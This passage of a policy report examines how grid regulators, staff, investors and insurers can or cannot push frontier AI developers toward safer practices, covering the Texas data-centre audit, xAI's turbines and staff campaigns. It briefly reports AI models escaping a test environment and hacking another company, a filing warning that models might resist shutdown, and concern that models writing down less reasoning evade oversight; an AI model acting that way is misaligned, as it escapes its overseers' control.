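| Local councils | Planning permission | Time to review new applications |
| Courts | Permission to keep running equipment | Compliance with pollution law |

These requests reflect what each body is responsible for. The chair of the Texas utility commission told the governor in July that even regulating the data-centre industry more broadly would require new legislation, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). An electricity regulator would have a much weaker legal basis for requesting tests of dangerous AI abilities.

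Many developers rent their machines, so the company that applies for power may also have no control over those tests. SpaceX provides Anthropic with 300 megawatts of capacity at the first Colossus site. If officials cut the power there over objections to how xAI tests its models, they would punish Anthropic.

### The Texas pause

In June 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told Texas regulators to make data centres pay for the electrical infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). On 3 August he ordered an audit of every data-centre project seeking a grid connection. No project could proceed until the audit was complete, and any that failed to comply would be refused.

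The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists what each project had to disclose:

- public money and tax breaks it received or expected;
- how much electricity it would use, and how much of that it would generate itself;
- its water use and cooling technology;
- what it would do about noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbours;
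- who owned or controlled it.

Nothing on the list concerns how anyone tests or guards AI models.

ERCOT responded the same day. It paused its first group study of large users and stopped approving the start of service for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. A 75-megawatt site could power 50,000 accelerators at 1.5 kilowatts each. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) explains that sites between 25 and 75 megawatts also had to answer questions, and stresses that the order was not a moratorium on building data centres.

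The exemptions were large. Linklaters, another law firm, points out that data centres already in operation were unaffected. Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, says the same of sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso, and projects that supplied all their own power. The exemption for self-powered projects gave developers in a hurry a reason to install gas turbines, which would add to local pollution.

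Abbott partly closed that route on 21 September by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres, including the air permits that gas turbines need. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners found the agency still approving some construction permits in October. The agency then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper.

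On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. The agency had resumed issuing environmental permits by 16 November, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information on the projects' effects on communities. One of the first permits went to SpaceX, for a planned $24 billion data centre in south Texas, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid pause was apparently still in force at the end of November. ERCOT is due to report by 10 December, and Hinojosa takes office in January.

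So far the pause has mainly delayed new connections. A large site ready to connect in August had lost nearly four months by the end of November, while existing sites could keep training and running models. The exemptions may lead some developers to choose other locations or use their own generators, but it is too early to count such moves. The order gave developers no new reason to test their models more thoroughly.

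The pause did show that control of electricity can make companies answer questions. The utility commission had earlier surveyed 377 data-centre firms about water and power, and only 28 (7 per cent) replied. The audit had more than 250 questions, but 95 per cent of projects answered once their grid connection depended on it, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The two groups aren't identical, but the gap in response rates is too large for that to explain much of it. ERCOT could also drop a project from its study for giving materially false information.

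A state could in principle use the same threat to find out about AI safety, by refusing to connect a site unless every developer using it had published a safety framework and allowed outside testing. Officials would then need people who could judge the answers, and a way to keep checking after the site opened, when they could no longer refuse the connection. A developer that disliked the condition could also build in another state. *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* (K&L Gates, 2026) criticises Texas for publishing no criteria for a passing answer, which leaves room for favouritism. Vague safety criteria would increase that risk.

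### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI used gas turbines to open its Memphis data centres without waiting for enough grid power. At the first site it ran as many as 35, which the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said lacked permits. According to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, xAI later removed 20 and got permits for the other 15.

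For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines counted as "mobile sources", which need no air permit, because each would stay on its trailer and be removed within a year.

The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. The complaint counts at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts, that could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. It asks the court to stop turbines running without permits, order better pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted every one of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be

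27 × $124,426 × 365 ≈ $1.2 billion a year

xAI has announced a $20 billion investment at Southaven, so even this unlikely sum would be about 6 per cent of the cost of the project. A court order to switch off the turbines could hurt the company more, because the chips they power would stand idle.

By July 2026 there were 69 turbines at Southaven. On 30 July the state regulator and xAI's subsidiary, MZX Tech, agreed a date by which each must stop. The inventory in the agreement gives this timetable:

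| Latest date to stop | Turbines | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 11 | 273 MW |
| December 2026 | 16 | 232 MW |
| March–July 2027 | 42 | 1,197 MW |

About 70 per cent of the temporary capacity can therefore run into 2027. The company may not bring in any more mobile turbines, and it must report every two weeks which ones it has shut down. It must also test the emissions of 14 turbines with more advanced pollution controls. Thirteen of those can run beyond the original one-year limit because supply problems have delayed some of the 41 permanent turbines that will replace the temporary ones. A turbine that breaks the conditions loses its exemption and needs a permit.

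In return, the regulator agreed that the company had not broken the state's permit rules. Environmental groups told the Memphis Flyer that the deal would allow another year of illegal pollution. Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year* (2026) judged the deal unlikely to slow the company's expansion. That seems right, because the permanent plant's capacity is about equal to the capacity still allowed to run in 2027.

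The NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi is a greater threat to the power supply. The Justice Department tried to end the suit in June, arguing that government agencies, including the Pentagon, rely on AI and that such suits can threaten national security. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). She has not yet decided whether to order any turbines shut off before a trial.

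The dispute has produced some pollution controls and a timetable for cleaner generation, but the plant hasn't moved, and emissions will fall only if the company keeps to the timetable. The agreement contains no term on AI safety. Mississippi's regulator was negotiating with a company that urgently needed power and had received a D for safety from the Future of Life Institute, but the regulator's job was to protect air quality. Neither this agreement nor Abbott's order rules out a safety condition in some other permit or power contract. But in both cases officials could delay a major AI project, and they used that leverage for purposes other than AI safety.

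### Power use as evidence

Electricity may be more useful for checking how much computing a developer does. If Tarn, the hypothetical developer with 200,000 accelerators, used 1.5 kilowatts for each throughout its 90-day training run, it would consume

300 megawatts × 24 hours × 90 days = 648,000 megawatt-hours

That is about 13 times the estimate for GPT-4, and far too much to hide from a utility. If Tarn had promised to use at most 100,000 of the same accelerators, its site should draw around 150 megawatts, and a meter reading of 300 megawatts would be good evidence that it had broken the promise.

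Outsiders can detect when a data center generates its own power. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, the case page for the NAACP's lawsuit, includes thermal drone footage of turbines running at Southaven. Journalists recorded the footage nearly two weeks after the federal environmental agency had ruled that such turbines need permits. The heat showed that the plant was operating, but not whether the electricity was being used to train a model or serve customers.

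Power use works best as an upper limit on how much computing a site can do. A site with 30 megawatts can't run 200,000 accelerators at full speed, whatever its owner claims. Inspectors would still need cloud records or checks built into the chips to tell whether a 300-megawatt site is training a model.

The limit also loosens as chips improve. A 300-megawatt site could run about 200,000 H100s or, at 1.8 kilowatts each, about 167,000 GB300s. Even the GB300's predecessor, the B200, has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H100, so the GB300 site could do the work of at least 380,000 H100s. An agreement that capped megawatts would have to lower the cap regularly or specify the chips.

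A developer could avoid a power cap by splitting work among several sites, just as it can avoid a reporting threshold for cloud computing. Four 74-megawatt sites would each fall just below the threshold for Texas's pause, but together they could power almost all of Tarn's accelerators. Inspectors would therefore need to know each site's tenants as well as its owner.

Texas now holds some of the information such a check would need, including projected power use and ownership, but most of it is confidential. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, and by 3 December the developers of only six had said they were willing. ERCOT then offered to publish each site's county instead of its coordinates, but publication remains voluntary.

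## How much can researchers and engineers make their employers do?

The people who run a developer's safety tests can tell when one is skipped, while utilities and cloud providers can't. Some of these employees also have skills the developer would struggle to replace, which gives it a reason to listen when they object.

### Why specialists are hard to replace

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, studied campaigns by AI researchers and technology workers between 2013 and 2019. He attributes their successes to a shared culture and to high demand for a small supply of specialists. Following labour economics, he defines bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side if there is no agreement, and to avoid or absorb one's own.

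Suppose the 20 people who run training at Tarn, the hypothetical developer, threaten to quit unless it tests its latest model for another month. Waiting would cost Tarn $150 million in sales. If they quit, nobody else can restart the next training run for 30 days, and Tarn's 200,000 accelerators stand idle at a rent of $2 an hour each:

200,000 × $2 × 24 hours × 30 days = $288 million

Tarn would lose less by agreeing to the tests. The 20 researchers risk little if a competitor would hire them the following week.

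Restarting takes so long because the team never wrote down much of what it knows, such as which settings make a large run fail. That knowledge is also useful to competitors, and California law voids most non-compete agreements, so a researcher can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days. British law gives employees less freedom to move. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some staff in Britain to non-compete terms of up to a year.

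Pay shows how scarce the best-known specialists have become. Belfield cites press figures of $300,000 to $500,000 a year, including shares, for people with little or no industry experience, and millions for top names. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that by 2025 packages for the most sought-after researchers had reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Only a few people can command such sums. Many ordinary engineers and the contractors who label training data have far less bargaining power.

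Specialists also move often. In 2025, before Meta's large hiring campaign that summer, the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. If that is right, the scarcity of top researchers can influence how companies behave even when nobody makes an explicit threat.

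### Visas and the freedom to quit

Many of these specialists are immigrants. MacroPolo, an American research group, found that in 2022, 37 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions came from the United States and 38 per cent came from China.

Companies usually hire skilled foreigners on H-1B visas, which are capped at 85,000 a year. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new applications for workers outside the country, initially for a year. From 2026 the government also changed the visa lottery, giving applicants at the highest wage level four entries and those at the lowest level one. Both changes favour rich employers. A frontier developer can easily pay $100,000 for a researcher it values at millions of dollars, but a non-profit that tests models might not be able to.

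An H-1B worker who resigns generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change visa status or leave the country. A star researcher can probably find a sponsor in time. Resigning is much riskier for someone whom competitors regard as a troublemaker, or who wants to leave the industry. Visa limits make specialists scarcer, but they also make it harder for some of them to use their bargaining power. A government that wanted employees to speak more freely could give them longer than 60 days.

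### What staff have demanded and obtained

The table lists the main cases in which AI company staff tried to change their employers' conduct.

| Case | Demand | People involved | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2018 | End work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project | 3,000 signatories | Google did not renew the contract and ruled out work on weapons |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Reinstate Sam Altman and replace the board | More than 700 of about 770 staff | Altman returned within five days and most directors left |
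| OpenAI, May 2024 | Let former staff criticise the company without losing shares | One prominent refusal, then press coverage | OpenAI withdrew the terms |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024–2026 | More caution, usually without a specific demand | Individual resignations | Publicity, but few changes clearly due to the resignations |
| Several developers, July 2026 | American support for ways to control the pace of AI development | 1,134 signatories at launch | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request |

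Google's part in Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, became public in March 2018. Employees had leaked information to the press, and their open letter came after the first stories, according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Less than 4 per cent of Google's workforce signed the letter. But the contract was small, reportedly about $9 million at first, and Belfield argues that companies selling to the public are more sensitive to bad publicity. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for a much larger Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it might conflict with the company's new AI principles.

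The employees changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Google's own restraint didn't last. In April 2024 it dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel, and more soon afterwards. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles the pledge not to build weapons, citing global competition over AI. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025), published nine months later, still cites Maven as evidence of what AI workers can achieve.

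Google laid off about 12,000 people in 2023, so many of its engineers were probably easier to replace in 2025 than in 2018, even as the most sought-after researchers became harder to find. Campaigns that depend on large numbers of ordinary employees may therefore have become less effective, while a few star researchers may have gained influence.

OpenAI's staff showed the most power in November 2023, after the board of the non-profit that controlled the company removed Altman, its chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid. Staff signed a letter threatening to leave, and the threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Even Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman, signed the letter.

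OpenAI's staff overruled the board's removal of Altman in less than a week, even though the board existed partly to put the company's mission ahead of profit. The board never said that it had removed him over safety, so his return was not simply a defeat for caution. The staff also had money at stake, because his removal endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

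Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had much less leverage in the dispute over its departure terms. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) credits press coverage for OpenAI's decision to drop the terms and notes that the law gave him little protection. OpenAI lost very little by dropping them, and keeping them would have been embarrassing. The change still matters for safety because former employees can reveal weaknesses that a company would rather not disclose.

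### Did "Pacing the Frontier" change any practice?

Far more AI company staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) than any earlier letter on safety. It had 1,134 signatories when it launched on 28 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon passed 1,200. The signatories warn that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

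The employees who signed the open letter asked their employers for nothing. Several company leaders signed too, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Endorsing the letter therefore committed a company to very little. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work, while Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. The AI commentator Zvi, who strongly supports the letter, stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it is a request to prepare mechanisms, not to slow down now.

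This wording attracted people who disagreed about what should happen next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Google's Danny Sawyer signed even though he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. A thousand people with such different views would struggle to agree on when to refuse to work.

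Some practices changed in the following months. In October, Anthropic announced that it would give staff of the evaluation organisation METR "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. OpenAI tried a similar arrangement with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of its findings. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases and that Anthropic delayed the main training of a recent model to improve security.

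These changes are hard to attribute to the letter. A week before it appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. METR's investigation of the attack came out in August, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Any of these events could have persuaded executives to accept more outside scrutiny, and the year's pauses in training followed security incidents.

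The evidence for staff influence is stronger on political questions. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI says it bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to public hostility towards AI.

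Since the endorsement, Anthropic and OpenAI have both released new models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi, *AI #195*). No release could have contradicted the endorsement, because the signatories never asked for a halt, so it is a poor test of whether the companies would accept a real constraint. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, and reports that many employees doubt the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely, and that some fear executives will put profit first.

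### When staff pressure works

The number of people who sign is a poor guide to the result. In April 2018 just 50 researchers threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over a centre it had opened with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. Like Google with Maven, it faced a specific demand that it could meet without giving up much, and outsiders could see whether it complied.

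Staff also have to know what their employer is doing. Google employees could organise against Maven because some colleagues had found out about it and told others. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a recent case in which most of Anthropic's staff had little chance to object. The company had privately circulated a draft federal law under which the government could halt training only by convincing a court in Washington of an imminent danger. After the text leaked and drew criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the section that would override state laws.

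Wiblin campaigns for more pressure of this kind and urges Anthropic's employees to keep objecting, so he has reason to stress its successes. Yet he says the changes Anthropic promised would not let states stop a dangerous training run. The company conceded smaller points but kept the restriction that mattered most to him.

Researchers' leverage also depends on timing. In the Tarn example, the 20 researchers had leverage because a training run was about to start. If they made the same demand in a quiet month, Tarn could hire replacements before any machines stood idle. OpenAI's staff also acted together and had somewhere else to work, whereas most people resign alone.

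A more basic objection is that employees may not want caution at all, because they own shares. The *Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Suppose a Tarn engineer owns $4 million of shares, and delaying a model for three months would lower their value by 5 per cent. The engineer would lose $200,000 if the model were delayed, and might keep quiet about any doubts about the test results.

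Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. The listing could make its staff more independent, because people who can sell their shares on an open market don't need the company's permission to cash in and leave. But those who keep their shares can check the price every day and are reminded of what a delay might cost them. Some people disregard this incentive, such as Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September and has pledged to donate his equity. Still, it would be unwise to rely on employees to favour safety when doing so could reduce their savings.

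### What happens after the cautious leave

Coxon's career shows the freedom and frustration of a sought-after specialist. He joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later with a warning about AI companies. Because his job was to make models more capable, the warning was harder to dismiss as a safety researcher's pessimism. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that important colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported him, which had not happened with earlier resignations.

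*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk rose sharply in the following days and that chief executives of frontier developers called for a slower pace. Coxon did not convert Amodei, who had already signed the July letter, but the publicity may have made it easier for him and his competitors to speak out.

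Inside a company, though, resignations can weaken support for caution. Suppose 60 of Tarn's 100 senior researchers want to delay a release, and 25 of them resign in protest. Only 35 of the remaining 75 then favour the delay, which is less than half. Hiring may reduce that share further, since people alarmed by the resignations are less likely to apply.

OpenAI disbanded the team that had been promised a fifth of the company's computing power soon after the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. That October, it also disbanded a team that advised on preparing for highly capable AI when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The resignations may have been more a symptom than a cause of the teams' decline, since people tend to leave after they have lost the argument. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) summarises a *New York Magazine*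 article based on interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One complaint was that leaders listened carefully and promised change but did not act.

More safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within days of each other in February 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Whether such departures help depends partly on where people go. Leike continued his safety work at a competitor, Anthropic. Brundage founded AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic publishes a good deal of safety research, but it is also another company competing to build the most capable models.

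A resignation probably does the most good when the person leaving reveals something outsiders can act on, or when colleagues who stay take up the demand. If neither happens, the developer loses a critic and can hire someone more agreeable.

### If AI does more of the research

Specialists will lose bargaining power if developers can automate their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

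The companies produced these figures themselves, and both benefit if investors believe that research is speeding up. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading the work. The figures also don't measure how easily a company could replace its staff. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. Coxon also said that researchers still had to supply ideas and direction.

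However, even partial automation could reduce the researchers' leverage at Tarn. If AI agents helped new staff restart the training run in 5 days instead of 30, the idle machines would cost $48 million, less than a third of the $150 million cost of a month of testing. Tarn would then save money by letting the 20 researchers go.

People who mainly write code would probably lose influence first. The few who decide what to research might gain influence, because each would direct more of the work, but many of them are executives or large shareholders. A company with fewer researchers would also have fewer witnesses to a skipped test. Employees who expect to lose influence therefore have a reason to seek lasting commitments now, preferably in law, since Google's voluntary promise not to build weapons lasted less than seven years.

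### Protection for those who speak up

Whistleblower laws can give employees more leverage by making it safer to object without resigning, but American law mostly protects people who report violations of the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, complained in an open letter that many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

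California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But it protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, so a researcher like Coxon, who worked on capability, might not qualify. The European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI Act, but this leaves out dangers that the Act doesn't prohibit.

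A broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has been before Congress since May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but the bill was still pending in November.

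Proving retaliation would remain difficult. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Some American whistleblower laws make this easier by requiring the employee to show only that their report contributed to the dismissal. The employer then has to prove it would have dismissed them anyway.

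Such a law might miss cases like OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. All three deny leaking anything. They had warned colleagues that models with new designs would write down less of their reasoning, making dangerous behaviour harder to notice.

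OpenAI said the three researchers had broken rules on sensitive information and that their dismissal was "not about raising safety concerns", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI did not publish its evidence. The researchers replied that the dismissals could frighten their former colleagues into silence, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak later told the *Journal* that colleagues had become afraid to talk to outside organisations.

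The federal bill is meant mainly to protect reports to the government, so it might not have helped employees in a dispute over contact with a non-profit. Developers also have a legitimate reason to keep designs secret, since a leak could help a competitor or a hostile state. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with outside auditors. Anthropic partly does this in its agreement with METR by telling employees to share information with METR's staff, but the agreement excludes model architectures, the subject that most worried Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

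## Do investors and large customers steer developers' safety practices?

Investors, like employees, profit when a developer's shares rise. Developers need outside investors to help pay for computing power and large customers to pay the bills that follow. Either group could use that need to ask for better testing, or for an earlier release and fewer restrictions. In 2026 the American government demanded both that Anthropic loosen its safeguards and that it tighten them.

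### What developers have promised to spend

Before listing its shares, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, or S-1, describing its largest contracts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes two of them. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion into 2029. The SpaceXAI payments come to about $3.1 billion a month once all the machines are running, which Anthropic expected in December.

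Anthropic's payments to one supplier, SpaceXAI, come to $9.3 billion over three months. That would have been more than half of Anthropic's $16.8 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments differ widely. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of $475 billion over the next decade, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The two figures probably cover different sets of agreements.

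Anthropic currently relies on outside money less than these sums suggest. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months arose mainly because its rising share price increased the recorded value of notes that convert into shares. Revenue from customers therefore covers its current costs, and investors' money is a reserve for larger future costs.

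OpenAI has needed investors more. Its compute budget for 2025 was about $17 billion, and CNBC put its revenue that year at about $13 billion. Even if OpenAI had spent all of that revenue on compute, investors or lenders would have had to cover at least a fifth of the bill. Its planned compute budget for 2026 was three times as large.

Some commitments are also less firm than they sound. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but the larger one probably included plans that OpenAI could still revise.

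### When a supplier funds its own customer

Circular financing, in which a supplier's investment returns to it as payment, extends beyond Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud deals. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed in turn to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. In February 2026, Nvidia also agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, far less than the $100 billion in the original letter of intent.

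A guarantee can have the same effect before any money changes hands. In September 2025 Nvidia promised to buy any computing capacity that the cloud provider CoreWeave could not sell, under an agreement worth $6.3 billion that runs until 2032. The promise makes it safer for a bank to lend CoreWeave money to buy more Nvidia chips.

A supplier's investment usually pays for only part of what the customer buys from it. Amazon has invested roughly $13 billion in Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald. That is about 12 per cent of the minimum Anthropic has agreed to spend with Amazon. Still, the arrangement gives each company a stake in how the other does. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, warned that a retreat by Amazon or Google would hurt Anthropic twice, because both are among its largest shareholders as well as its main business partners.

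These stakes give suppliers mixed motives. Nvidia owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has less reason than either company to care which releases a model first. But it sells more chips when both train larger models, and it would lose sales if they agreed to slow down.

### Why fixed bills discourage delay

A contract that a developer can't cancel makes extra testing more expensive. Suppose that Tarn, the hypothetical developer, has finished a model and is considering another month of tests, which would again cost it $150 million in sales. It has set aside half of its 200,000 accelerators to run the new model for customers, and they will stand idle until the release. At $2 an hour each, their rent for the month is

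100,000 × $2 × 24 hours × 30 days = $144 million

If Tarn could return those machines for a month, the extra tests would cost it only $6 million overall. Under a fixed contract it pays the rent anyway, so the tests cost the full $150 million.

Lenders are partly responsible for "take-or-pay" contracts, under which customers pay for computing capacity whether or not they use it. CoreWeave has borrowed billions of dollars against these contracts, and a lender would offer less if customers could leave whenever a safety test went badly.

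Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that developers release models often, with only small improvements in each, because they need to fund training. They don't test whether developers instead release models quickly because their competitors do. Their description of developers as unusually indebted also fits Anthropic poorly, given its cash reserves. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 after security incidents, so financial pressure can't be overwhelming.

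Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, describes using AI to improve AI as central to its business and expects to lose to competitors if it fails at this. The company also declines to slow down alone. Investors who bought shares on that basis would have grounds to complain if it later stopped for a year while OpenAI carried on.

### What investors have asked for

Some investors have set explicit conditions, but the best-known one concerned ownership. In March 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise itself as a more conventional company by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the reorganisation in October. The condition was easy to check, and $20 billion depended on it. The investors could have attached a safety condition in the same way, though no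 such condition is public.

At Anthropic, shareholders have little formal power to demand anything. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several classes of share:

| Who holds the shares | What they can decide |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake | Elects most of the board |
| The seven founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1 per cent of votes on general matters, including the remaining directors |
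| Public investors | One vote per share, but always outvoted if the founders agree |
| Mainly strategic business partners | No vote, except where the law requires one |

The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that public shareholders will have no say in running the company. This protects Anthropic both from investors who want a hasty release and from those who want more testing. Anthropic's trust is supposed to represent the public interest. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he doubts that it is really an AI safety body.

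Shareholders can still sell their shares. If many did, Anthropic would find it harder to raise money and its employees' shares would lose value. But the company couldn't tell from a falling price alone whether investors were unhappy about its safety practices or about something else, such as slow growth.

### Insurers and the stock market

Insurers have a clearer reason to care about accidents, because they pay for them. An insurer could charge Tarn less if it protected its model weights well, or refuse to cover a model that no outsider had tested. But insurers seem to have mostly avoided covering the largest AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources thought the amount was much lower. The following month, the newspaper reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators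 to let them exclude AI-related claims from their policies.

Insurers need past claims to set a price, and there is no record of catastrophic AI accidents. With a $300 million coverage limit, the insurer would also bear only a small share of the loss if a model helped attackers shut down a bank or a power grid. There is no public case of an insurer requiring a frontier developer to run a particular safety test.

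The stock market has had a more visible effect, on disclosure. *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models might resist shutdown, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also lists the dispute with the Pentagon as a risk. Anthropic had already published much of this voluntarily, but a listed company has to keep its disclosures up to date, and investors can sue if they are misleading.

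Such warnings are a weak form of safety disclosure. Companies list every risk they can think of because doing so protects them in court, and a general warning that models might misbehave doesn't show how a particular model performed in testing. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to make Anthropic look like a normal company.

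### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

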